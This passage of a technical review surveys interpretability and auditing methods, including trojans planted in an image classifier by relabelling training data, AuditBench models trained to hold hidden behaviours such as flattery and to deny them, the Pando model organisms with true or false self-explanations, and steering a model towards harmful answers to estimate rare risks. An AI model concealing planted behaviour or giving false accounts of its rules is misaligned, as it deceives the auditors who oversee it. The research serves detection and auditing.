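| One-token texts | 72.7% | 88.5% |

Testing and revising the descriptions raised the score by 9.3 points when DAFI started from natural inputs and by 15.8 when it started from unnatural ones, so the benefit of testing doesn't depend on unnatural starting evidence. Scores were lower with the unnatural start, by 9.4 points before revision and 2.9 after. However, DAFI tested its descriptions on texts written for the purpose in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show whether counterexamples from a natural collection would have worked as well.

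A search of existing text could probably have found many of the counterexamples in these studies, because the most informative ones are ordinary language. "Catalytic converter", for example, appears all over the web, and a text search would find it at once. Writing new text is more useful when the researcher needs two texts that differ in only one respect, such as the bakery sentence in two languages, or a rare combination, such as a calm complaint. Even then, the text can be something a person might easily have written. In the work on images, people also learned more from photographs than from the unnatural inputs of feature visualisation, which are produced without testing any hypothesis.

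Unnatural texts seem more useful for finding what a feature can respond to. One feature was inactive on every one-token text, but when DAFI put "Despite" before each token, 39 of them activated it, including "flawless" and "manageable". A researcher would then have to check ordinary sentences that begin with "Despite" to see whether this matters in practice. The "dead" features that Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated mostly with one-token texts would also have to be checked on ordinary text.

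One-token texts can also save computation, but only for a few features. For a single feature, the scan and an average share of the follow-up tests required the model to process about 595,000 tokens, compared with 4.7 million for the collection of ordinary text. All features can share one pass through that collection, whereas DAFI ran its follow-up tests separately for each feature. At the average rate in this experiment, ordinary text takes less computation once there are about 51 features.

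A text written to test a feature can also be fluent but unrepresentative of the model's usual input. In the Portuguese task, some agents chose features that had looked promising on texts the agents wrote themselves, but those features were inactive on an unseen Portuguese sentence about rain and active on an English warranty statement. DAFI's Input score can't detect this failure because a language model also writes the texts used to compute it.

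A better experiment would give the same agent the same number of tests under three conditions: searching a natural collection, writing ordinary sentences, and writing anything. It would then score the final descriptions on randomly chosen natural text, including passages that activate the feature only moderately. DAFI's description of the feature as responding to Italian words got a perfect score, but it would probably do badly on this natural text because most of the known natural passages that activate the feature contain "the".

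## Tests on models with planted behaviour

Nobody knows the correct description of an ordinary feature, so researchers can score a description only against more texts or other descriptions. To test methods against a known answer, they can train a behaviour into a model and see which methods find it. They call such a model a *model organism*, or a *trojan* if a particular trigger in the input causes a wrong output. Liu and Chen tested interventions this way, using planted hidden pathways.

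Planting also lets researchers control whether the natural data contain the trigger. If the data contain it, observation has a fair chance. If they don't, only constructed inputs or traces inside the network can reveal it. (A trigger as narrow as the bump in the three-neuron network could defeat any search over inputs.)

### Trojans in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They planted each trojan by relabelling between one in 3,000 and one in 1,500 of the training images.

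| Type (four of each) | Example | How often the triggers worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | A smiley pasted anywhere gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | Redrawing the image in the style of elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | A fork in the photograph gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

The first test covered 16 attribution methods, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output. The task was easy, because the images already contained a patch trigger and the methods only had to highlight it. Most still struggled to beat an edge detector, which ignores the network. Only occlusion, which covers part of the image and measures how the output changes, beat it consistently. Five of the six methods that alter the input beat the edge detector on average, compared with one of the ten based on gradients.

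The next seven methods synthesised images without access to any image containing the trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at ten of its images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. On average, people chose correctly no more than half the time with any method, and no method worked for the style triggers. Two popular versions of feature visualisation showed no convincing success. The best of the seven used an image generator to make patches that cause the wrong output when pasted into other images.

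These results don't show that synthesis beats attribution, because the two groups did different tasks and were scored differently. The benchmark also leaves out the simplest passive method, which is to look at the photographs that the network assigns to each class. Forks triggered relabelling in about one training image in 1,500. If forks are equally common in ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, about 33 would contain one, and the network would label about ten of those as cicadas. The set has only 50 real cicadas, so someone looking through the photographs labelled "cicada" would probably notice the forks. They wouldn't find the smiley, because no ordinary photograph has that patch pasted into it.

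### Searching natural images for a trigger

Casper and colleagues also added two methods of their own. One of them, SNAFUE, is pool selection guided by synthesised inputs. It synthesises ten patches that cause the wrong output and records the activations they produce near the end of the network. It then finds the 300 patches with the most similar activations among about 265,000 natural ones, pastes each into other images and keeps the ten that work best. SNAFUE was among the best methods on average, so people could learn about as much from natural patches as from synthetic ones.

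It did less well in a later contest, which Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. The best earlier method had led people to the right trigger 49 percent of the time, and an improved image generator beat that rate. Entrants also had to guess four secret natural-feature triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) by any method.

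| Entry | How it looks for the trigger | Secret triggers guessed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SNAFUE | Searches natural patches | 1 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Optimises an image to excite the output class | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | Optimises a patch, captions it, then redraws it with a generative model | 3 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Trains an image generator to make patches | 4 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Measures how sensitive the class is to each of a list of concepts | 4 of 4 |

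TextCAVs translates a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's activation space and computes how much a small step in that direction would raise the score for the class. It doesn't synthesise images, so this result isn't evidence for synthesis.

The two perfect entries both compared the trojaned network with a clean one. This helps to distinguish a trojan's trigger from the ordinary associations of a class. The SNAFUE entrant guessed boxing gloves for the punching-bag trojan and a barrel for the drum trojan. Networks can sensibly make these associations without a trojan, and a clean network would have shown them too. Someone investigating a naturally trained network usually has no clean copy to compare it with. Four triggers and five teams are also too few to rank the methods.

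### Auditing language models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a much larger test for language models. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained them not to admit it. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training against confessions, which gave 56 models. An auditing agent could chat with each model, usually had one extra tool, and made ten guesses about the behaviour.

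The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It had a second language model write many varied openings, without the usual chat format, for the target to continue. A similar tool that made the target write the user's side of the conversation reached 53.2 percent, and one that made it continue a reply already started for it reached 51.6 percent. The same three techniques gave no improvement over chat when the agent had to write the inputs itself. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

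SAEs and the logit lens (which converts a middle layer's activations directly into scores for output tokens) added little. This comparison favours the tools that write prompts, because the SAEs and logit lens read activations from only 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts relates to Russia, the activations may contain nothing about it. The results therefore suggest that trying a wide range of inputs mattered more than looking closely at a narrow range.

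The results also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour. Text completion succeeded in up to 87 percent of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, presumably because those models tend to reproduce such documents. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training not to confess, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

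### The elicitation confounder

An auditor with an internal tool may succeed only because the model reveals its behaviour when prompted. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the *elicitation confounder*. This affects real audits. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, trained medical models to favour certain answers depending on a patient's race, sex or age. The written reasoning behind biased answers cited race as a factor 79 percent of the time for the racial bias, but cited age only 9 percent of the time for the age bias. An auditor who could only prompt the models did best on race and worst on age.

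Zhong and colleagues control for this by choosing which explanation, if any, each model is trained to give. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each with its own hidden rule for a yes/no decision, such as whether to buy a car. Every input lists ten fields, such as price, colour and condition, and the rule is a decision tree that tests between one and four of them. A third of the models learned to give the true rule as their explanation, a third learned to give a false rule based on other fields, and a third learned no explanation.

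An agent saw a model's answers to ten random inputs, along with the output of one tool on the same inputs. It wrote down a rule, and a second language model applied that rule to 90 new inputs. These are the percentages of the model's answers that the rule predicted:

| Information besides the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
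| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but a program votes over possible trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the explanation was true, reading it worked better than any internal tool. When it was absent or false, gradients and RelP (a modified form of gradient calculation) gained about 3 to 5 points, and the other internal tools gained almost nothing.

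Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what an internal tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten answers, $V$ the explanation, $X$ a new input, $Y$ the model's answer to it and $W$ the tool's output. For the best possible predictor, adding $W$ improves accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)},$$

where $I$ is the information that $W$ gives about $Y$ beyond everything else the predictor has. If $W$ adds no information, the gain is zero.

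But a language model isn't the best possible predictor. The last row of the table comes from a program that samples many decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten answers and takes a vote among the rest. Without access to the model's internals, it did about as well as gradients, and with false explanations it nearly matched RelP. The program has an advantage because it is built to assume that the rule is a tree. Even so, part of the gain from gradients could come from compensating for the agent's poor use of the ten answers.

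The evidence for gradients is stronger when the task is to identify which fields the rule uses. F1 combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that are named. Without explanations, RelP had an F1 of 78 percent, compared with 68 for the voting program and 62 for the agent with no tool. RelP's lead over the agent with no tool in predicting answers was also larger with answers to three inputs (about 10 points) than with answers to ten.

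### Why gradients tracked the decision

Let $\Delta$ be the logit difference between "yes" and "no", and let $e_t$ be the vector that represents token $t$ at the model's input. The gradient score for that token is

$$s_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert,$$

and a field's score is the sum over its tokens. It measures how much the decision would change if the field's input changed slightly. A field that the rule ignores should score low even if the model represents it very clearly.

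SAE features and the logit lens describe the model's state. If the text mentions a BMW, a feature for BMWs will be active whether or not the brand affects the decision. Zhong and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how much of the variation in each tool's scores depends on which field is being scored, and how much additional variation depends on whether the rule uses that field.

| Tool | Which field it is | Whether the rule uses it |
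| --- | --- | --- |
| RelP | 3% | 56% |
| Gradients | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| SAE features, by activation | 10% | 2% |
| SAE features, by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The last row shows that a gradient is useful only if someone can interpret the features it identifies. The SAE features with the largest gradients had descriptions like "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions", which almost never named a field of a car advertisement. Some of these features may have mattered to the decision, but the agent had no way to connect them with price or colour.

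Gradients aren't reliable everywhere, as their poor results on the image trojans show. Summing the scores over each named field probably helped here by averaging out some of the noise, but it can also give an irrelevant field a high score. For one model whose rule depended only on whether the car was used, RelP gave condition a score of 7.85 and price 6.82. Price probably scored high because a number such as 37259 takes up several tokens.

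### What chosen queries could add

The ten inputs in *Pando* were random, and Zhong and colleagues name adaptive querying as a natural next step. We can estimate what it would add. A tree that tests four fields has 16 leaves (final outcomes). If every split is balanced, a random input has a 1/16 chance of reaching a given leaf, and the chance that ten inputs all miss it is $(15/16)^{10}$, or about 52 percent. On average, ten random inputs reach fewer than eight of the 16 leaves. It takes 47 random inputs to have a 95 percent chance of reaching a particular leaf. This helps explain why every method did badly on these trees, with accuracies between 57 and 61 percent.

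If the agent could choose its inputs, it could start with one car and change one field at a time. If the answer flips, the field matters, at least for that car. Testing all ten fields takes 11 queries, as long as each change to a numeric field is large enough to cross the rule's threshold. Zhong and colleagues produced their answer key in essentially the same way, varying one field at a time and counting it as relevant if the output changed more than 1 percent of the time.

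The test misses a field if changing it leads to a different leaf with the same answer. Suppose the model recommends a used car only if it costs less than $50,000 and has all-wheel drive, and recommends a new car unless it costs more than that and has all-wheel drive. Starting from an expensive used car with front-wheel drive, the answer is "no":

| Change | New answer | Does the test find the field? |
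| --- | --- | --- |
| Used to new | Yes | Yes |
| Expensive to cheap | No | No |
| Front-wheel to all-wheel drive | No | No |

Price and drivetrain both matter, but the agent would have to change them together to flip the answer. If it started from a cheap used car with all-wheel drive, it would find price and drivetrain but miss condition. In a four-field tree with eight "yes" and eight "no" leaves in random positions, one starting point misses a given relevant field with probability 7/15 (47 percent). A second starting point lowers this to roughly 22 percent but doubles the number of queries.

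A binary search between two cars that get different answers takes fewer queries. If the cars differ in eight fields, the agent changes four of them in the first car to match the second. The new car must get a different answer from one of the two originals, so the agent repeats the step with that pair. After three queries, it has two cars that differ in only one field and get different answers, so that field must matter. This search can't fail on a rule like the one above.

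Ten queries are enough for one or two such searches. If the agent named only the fields it had confirmed, its F1 on a four-field tree would be 40 percent with one confirmed field and 67 percent with two. With random inputs, the agent scored 34 percent without tools and 57 percent with RelP. So chosen queries might do about as well as RelP at this task, without any access to the model's internals. The agent could also use RelP to find candidate fields and then use queries to confirm them. The queries would produce some false alarms, because the models only had to follow their rules on 95 percent of inputs.

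Ten yes/no answers cannot recover a whole four-field rule, however the queries are chosen. There are 210 ways to choose four fields from ten, and 12,618 ways to assign eight "yes" and eight "no" answers so that all four fields matter. That makes about 2.6 million possible rules, even if the agent already knows every threshold. Distinguishing them takes at least 21 bits, and ten yes/no answers provide at most ten. This limit doesn't apply to gradients, because each one returns a number for every field. Adaptive querying should therefore help most with simpler rules or larger query budgets.

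Agents also have to use their freedom to ask more questions. In the medical audits, Wang and colleagues allowed the auditor 15 turns of questioning and encouraged it to use them, but with prompting alone it stopped after an average of 3.4 turns.

### How planted behaviour differs from learned behaviour

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which leaves traces that ordinary training may not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) recorded activations before and after fine-tuning on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web passages unrelated to the planted behaviour, and averaged the difference. When they added this average difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist,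 it wrote about cakes. An agent with this evidence identified the general subject of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only prompt the models.

Fine-tuning a model to plant a behaviour changes its activations on all inputs, which complicates the reason for planting one. Researchers can leave the trigger out of the natural data, but a passive method may still find it through these changes. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, though it sometimes also weakened the planted behaviour.

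Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method affects whether internal tools can find a planted habit. They used seven methods to plant three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in military contexts, in small models, and adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often under every method. The tools' success rates still varied widely between methods, and no ranking of the methods held for every habit and tool. Habits were often harder to find when planted in either of two more realistic ways. In one, the researchers repeated part of the model's original training with the habit worked into the data. In the other, they trained a clean model on the outputs of a model that already had the habit. Tests on ordinary fine-tuned models therefore probably overstate how well internal tools work.

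Zhong and colleagues argue that this makes their negative results more worrying, since tools that fail on simple planted rules are unlikely to succeed on harder, real ones. They assume that planting a behaviour never makes it harder to find, but fine-tuning can also damage a model. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that their average score on a test of chat quality had fallen from 7.5 to 6.4. When they planted the same rules by another training method, the average was about 7.1. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most.

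Part of the logit lens's failure in *Pando* may therefore come from the damage to the model. SAEs may have done poorly partly because researchers had trained them on the original model, before it had any rule about cars. However, Wang and colleagues found mixed results on whether healthier models are easier to read. A relative of the logit lens recovered more about the racial bias from medical models that kept more of their chat quality, but less about the biases involving sex and age.

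## Choosing the next experiment adaptively

The *Pando* agents had to work with ten random inputs, but researchers usually choose their own and use the results of earlier interventions to decide what to try next. This can save effort but makes the results harder to interpret. If a researcher keeps returning to the kinds of intervention that failed, failures will be more common in their notes than among interventions in general.

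### The interventions are part of the claim

An interchange intervention accuracy of 90 percent is an average over some collection of swaps and some collection of inputs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes both collections explicit. Let $\mathcal D$ be the distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ the distribution of interventions, and $Y$ the score of a single test, between 0 and 1. An experiment then estimates

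$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal D,\; I\sim\Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,].$$

Changing $\Pi$ changes $\theta$, even if the network and the proposed explanation stay the same. Asiaee shows how large the difference can be in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The explanations are simplified networks that keep only some of the 512 units in one layer. Each test replaces the activations of some kept units with those from another image, in both the simplified and the original network, and checks whether the two networks' answers agree.

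| Simplified network | Agreement, each unit swapped with probability 0.1 | Agreement, each unit swapped with probability 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 units, chosen by how much they vary | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| 256 units, merged by fitted maps | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| 128 units, chosen by how much they vary | 91.7% | 49.3% |
| 128 units, merged by fitted maps | 95.6% | 48.3% |

A paper could truthfully report the first network's fidelity as 99 percent or 69 percent. The choice also affects comparisons between methods. With 128 units, merging is better under light swapping, but the two methods perform about equally under heavy swapping, where the margin of error is 4.6 points.

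### What an estimate costs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of tests that is always enough, however the scores are distributed. For an interval of half-width $\varepsilon$ that misses the true average with probability at most $\delta$, it is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

A 95 percent interval of half-width 0.05 therefore needs $\ln(40)/0.005$, or 738 tests.

Suppose that 10 percent of the interventions in $\Pi$ look likely to fail. The researcher draws half of the tests from $\Pi$ as before and the other half from the suspicious group, which makes up 55 percent of all tests as a result. If half of the suspicious interventions fail and 1 percent of the rest do, the true failure rate across $\Pi$ is 5.9 percent, but about 28 percent of the researcher's tests will fail.

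To correct for this, the researcher multiplies each result by an *importance weight*, $w = \Pi(I)/q(I)$, where $q(I)$ is the probability with which they chose that intervention. A suspicious intervention gets a weight of $0.10/0.55 = 0.18$ and any other gets $0.90/0.45 = 2$. The weighted average then equals 5.9 percent in expectation. This still works if the researcher changes $q$ after every test, as long as they choose each $q$ before seeing the next result.

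No weight can exceed 2 here, because at least half of the tests come from $\Pi$. In general, if a share $\alpha$ of the tests goes to suspected failures, the largest possible weight is $1/(1-\alpha)$. The number of tests required by Hoeffding's inequality grows with the square of this maximum weight, so the same guarantee now takes 2,952 tests instead of 738.

That is the worst case, and the actual effect depends on whether the suspicion was right. In this example it was, so the weighted results vary less than random ones would, and the same precision takes fewer than half as many tests as random testing. If both groups instead failed 5.9 percent of the time, it would take nearly twice as many.

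### Checking results along the way

These figures assume that the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. Someone who checks the score after every test and stops when it looks good has many more chances to be misled. Asiaee therefore uses *confidence sequences*, which are intervals that, with 95 percent probability, contain the true average at every check. The simplest kind divides the permitted 5 percent chance of error among all possible stopping points. For a half-width of 0.05, this is expensive:

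| | All tests random | Half aimed at suspected failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of tests fixed in advance | 738 | 2,952 |
| Results checked after every test | 4,172 | about 19,100 |

A better kind accounts for how much the scores actually vary. For each possible value $m$ of the average, a hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets on every test that the average is not $m$. If $m$ is correct, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore rule out $m$ once the gambler has 20 dollars. If every test passes, a gambler who bets against a failure rate of 10 percent, using the largest bet that Asiaee allows, multiplies the money by 1.05 each time and reaches 20 dollars after 62 tests.

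In the digit experiment, the network with no units removed needed 64 tests to establish at least 90 percent fidelity this way, compared with 889 using the simpler sequence. Asiaee reports needing 10 to 30 times fewer tests across the experiments. Much of this reduction arises because the simpler sequence uses more tests than necessary. A researcher who commits to 29 tests in advance and sees them all pass can rule out a failure rate of 10 percent, because $0.9^{29}$ is less than 0.05.

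Asiaee also applied the method to GPT-2 small and the sentences about Mary and John. Patching circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads from a normal prompt into a corrupted one restored an average of 95.9 to 97.2 percent of the preference for the correct name. For the 13-head circuit, it took 102 tests with betting to establish at least 90 percent recovery and 357 to establish at least 95 percent. With the simpler sequence, it took 1,875 tests to establish 90 percent, and 2,000 were not enough to establish 95 percent.

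All of these tests were chosen at random, so they don't show whether adaptive sampling would have helped. The score also counts any patch that overshoots as a perfect recovery. Even a precise estimate can measure the wrong thing, because a patch that works through a dormant pathway would pass as easily as any other. Asiaee says explicitly that the method doesn't address this.

### Random sampling against adaptive sampling

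Asiaee compared random and adaptive sampling directly in the digit network. One adaptive sampler favoured units with large outgoing weights. Another favoured units that had been involved in earlier failures, updating its preferences after every 100 tests. Both sent 30 percent of their tests to the favoured units. These are the median numbers of tests over five runs:

| Task | Random | Favouring large weights | Favouring past failures |
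| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show that fidelity is below 70% (it was about 55%) | 88 | 201 | 118 |
| Show that fidelity is at least 90% (it was about 92%) | 1,217 | 1,708 | 3,800 |

Random sampling had the best median on both tasks, but the sampler that learned from past failures came close on the first task and did best in three of the five runs. Asiaee therefore describes adaptive sampling as more useful for finding failures than for certifying high fidelity.

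However, the first task was a poor test of this. Nearly half of all random interventions failed, so failures were easy to find by chance. The sampler also did not update until after 100 tests, when the typical random run had already finished.

When fidelity is high, nearly every test passes, so there are few failures to concentrate on, but the intervals still have to allow for larger weights. In another set of runs, on a simplified network with 99 percent fidelity, establishing 90 percent fidelity took a median of 64 tests with random sampling and 255 when 70 percent of tests went to the favoured units.

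### Finding a counterexample and estimating an average

Suppose that one intervention in 1,000 belongs to a family that always fails, and that nothing else fails. Random testing takes 1,000 tests on average to find a counterexample, while a researcher who suspects the family needs only one test. But that test doesn't reveal the overall failure rate, which also depends on how common the family is and whether the other 99.9 percent of interventions pass. Testing the family repeatedly provides no evidence about the other interventions.

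Adaptivity has limited value for estimating averages. *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) gives the classical result that, for linear problems such as calculating the average of a function, choosing measurements in light of earlier ones can reduce the worst-case error by at most a factor of two. For smooth functions, *Monte Carlo integration of $C^r$ functions with adaptive variance reduction* (2022) reports that adaptive methods usually don't make the error shrink at a faster rate, though they can make it considerably smaller at every sample size. Adaptivity does improve the rate in some other problems, such as those solved by binary search.

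A constant factor can still be large when failures are rare and concentrated. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, note that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth that size takes about ten million random samples. They generated around 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by varying the names and numbers. Their sampler runs for ten rounds, starting with values chosen at random and then favouring those that appeared in failures. Importance weights correct the final estimate for this bias.

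For one problem, 81 percent of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved the number 35, and the method needed 156 times fewer samples than random testing. For another, where the same model failed more often and on a wider range of values, the method saved no samples. Most of the savings were between these extremes, typically more than a factor of two. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Kim and colleagues calculated each one with the best sample sizes they tried, which a researcher would not know in advance. The method also can't adapt until it finds a failure. If one sample in 100,000 is a failure, a first round of 1,000 samples has a 1 percent chance of containing one.

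In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) avoided this slow start by intervening inside the model. They estimated how often a safety-trained model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They steered the model towards harmful answers with a mean difference, sampled from the steered model, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the steered one. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have a 5 percent chance of containing at least one harmful answer.

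Here an intervention can give an accurate estimate of natural behaviour even if the steered activations are unnatural. The steering only has to produce useful candidate answers, because the original model supplies the exact probability of each one. The estimate can still be too low if the original model can give kinds of harmful answer that the steered model rarely produces. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, periodically shifting effort towards unfinished answers whose activations suggest that the rare event is likely. They also report better efficiency than direct sampling.

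Most patching experiments can't be corrected this way. A researcher can calculate how likely a model was to write a given text, but usually not how likely an ordinary input was to produce a patched activation. Importance weights can turn one distribution of interventions into another, but not into the natural distribution.

### Experiments designed to separate hypotheses

Adaptivity helps more when the goal is to identify which of several mechanisms is correct, because one well-chosen experiment can eliminate many candidates. *ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated agents that learn from rewards. In each experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, and a table written in advance determines which choices earn a reward on each trial. The researchers see only the agent's choices and rewards, and have to recover the variables it tracks and how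 those variables influence one another.

ATLAS fits many small recurrent networks to the data so far, with a penalty on unnecessary connections, and keeps several that predict well. It then changes the reward table one entry at a time, keeping any change that makes the networks easier to tell apart by their choices. Once no change helps, it runs the experiment on the real agent, adds the result to the data and fits new networks. This resembles Freund and colleagues' method, which queries only inputs on which two hypotheses that fit the data so far disagree, except that ATLAS constructs its own inputs.

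The method designed experiments unlike those researchers usually run. To distinguish a slow learner from a faster one, it rewarded one option for a while, then both, then the other, and left out a single reward in the middle of the pattern. It included this omission in all ten independent runs.

ATLAS's 100 experiments were enough to recover the correct structure in all eight runs, for both of the agents tested. Random rewards needed 1,000 experiments to do as well. A standard design from the literature also needed 1,000 for one agent and never matched ATLAS for the other. ATLAS's advantage was smaller on other measures. For example, its 100 experiments matched 500 random ones in how well the recovered model's internal states corresponded to the first agent's.

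Behaviour alone doesn't generally determine mechanism, as the tic-tac-toe lookup table showed. ATLAS could recover the structure because both agents were simple and the candidate networks could represent them. An earlier study had already used the same kind of network on these two agents. Éltető and colleagues cite other work in which random experiments did better than adaptive ones, because a learner whose candidates were all wrong kept testing a narrow range of conditions. With a language model, the candidates are more likely to all be wrong, because nobody has a list that is sure to include the truth.

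ATLAS also uses more computation to reduce the number of experiments, since it trains new networks from scratch in every round. This makes sense for experiments on people or animals. But for a trained network, another thousand forward passes will often take less computation than training a new set of models to choose the best hundred.

### Learning to search for circuits

Searching for a circuit also involves a series of choices, because the effect of removing one connection can depend on which others are already gone. ACDC, a widely used method, tests connections one at a time and removes those that make little difference, starting the search over for each new behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train a single program that could search for circuits in GPT-2 small across different behaviours.

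GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 connections between components. For each behaviour, a gradient-based method called EAP-IG ranks them and keeps the top 3,000. Khadka's program then removes connections in batches, running the model after each cut to measure how far its predictions have moved from the original, and decides when to stop. Khadka trained the program on twelve variants of three behaviours. With no further training, it found circuits for seven others with faithfulness scores of at least 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match to the full model and 0 is no better than cutting every connection.

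The search procedure transfers to new behaviours, but it was rarely the best choice when the target score was 0.9. The table gives the number of connections in each circuit, with forward passes in brackets. EAP-IG needs very few passes.

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG alone | MechRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gendered pronouns | 67 (4,155) | 100 | 390 (2,422) |
| Mary and John | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
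| Simple syllogisms | 108 (7,682) | not reached with 3,000 | 290 (2,446) |
| Country capitals | not reached | 3,000 | not reached |

ACDC found the smallest circuit for nine of the ten behaviours compared. EAP-IG does well when a few connections produce the behaviour and badly when many contribute to it, which suggests that testing connections in sequence helps most when their effects depend on one another. MechRL's results support this. Choosing a circuit of the same size by EAP-IG score would have left out 30 to 50 percent of the connections MechRL kept, and removing those connections lowered faithfulness for nine of the ten behaviours.

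The pass counts in the table exclude training, which took about 600,000 passes. MechRL used about 5,800 fewer passes per behaviour than ACDC on average, so it would need around 100 new behaviours to make up for its training. That estimate assumes no further training, but the results for the seven new behaviours in Khadka's comparison, including three of the rows above, come from versions trained for an extra 40,000 passes each. The initial ranking also limits the method. Khadka excluded induction, one of the best-understood behaviours in language models, because a faithful circuit would have required about 16,000 candidate connections.

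*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured how much self-repair can mislead a search that removes parts one at a time. In the Mary and John task, disabling the heads that normally copy the name had an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for disabling their backups. When the researchers held later components at their ordinary values to stop them compensating, the effect was 1.16 for the name-copying heads and 0.60 for the backups.

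The JuntaLearner method patches randomly drawn sets of attention heads and makes heads from the most effective sets more likely to appear in later draws. It starts with large sets, which can include both a component and its backup, and gradually shrinks them to isolate the heads that matter. Starting with large sets gave better results than using single heads throughout in all three language models tested. On measures of whether a circuit is necessary for a task and specific to it, JuntaLearner beat the gradient-based methods and did at least as well as patching every head separately. Its computation doesn't grow with the number of heads, whereas separate patching needs a forward pass for each head on every prompt.

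### Networks that intervene on themselves

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) proposes that a network could run such experiments on its own components and learn from the results. The main tests used an artificial network with 24 components, some redundant and some that worked only in pairs. The system disabled each component alone, then disabled some pairs, and trained a model to predict the effect of disabling pairs it had not tried. This "self-model" is a separate set of decision trees, so an outside researcher could run the same procedure.

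As the number of randomly chosen pairs tested rose from 4 to 56, out of 276 possible, the average prediction error fell from 0.034 to 0.015. Tomaszewski also tried choosing pairs by a rule that favoured components with similar connections, correlated activations and large individual effects, but this did no better than random choice. This may be because redundant components have small individual effects, so the rule partly steered the system away from the pairs it most needed to test. The rule also fixed the order of the pairs before any pair was tested, so the experiment doesn't show whether choosing them adaptively would have helped.

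In an earlier experiment on the same kind of network, the simplest baseline, adding up the two components' individual effects, predicted untested pairs with an error of 0.004, compared with 0.027 for the trained model, because most pairs don't interact. On a small set of pairs chosen because they do interact, the trained model had the lower error, 0.028 against 0.054, but a version trained only on single components did better still, at 0.021. The trained model identified redundant pairs well but failed almost completely on components that work only together.

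Tomaszewski then had the system choose the pair to disable that would cause the least damage. On a scale from 0 for the best available choice to 1 for the worst, the trained model averaged 0.26, adding individual effects averaged 0.29, and random choice averaged 0.38. The difference between the trained model and adding individual effects was not statistically significant. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, a related method for choosing which parts of the network to reinforce against damage did no better than directly testing the same number of candidate repairs and picking the best.
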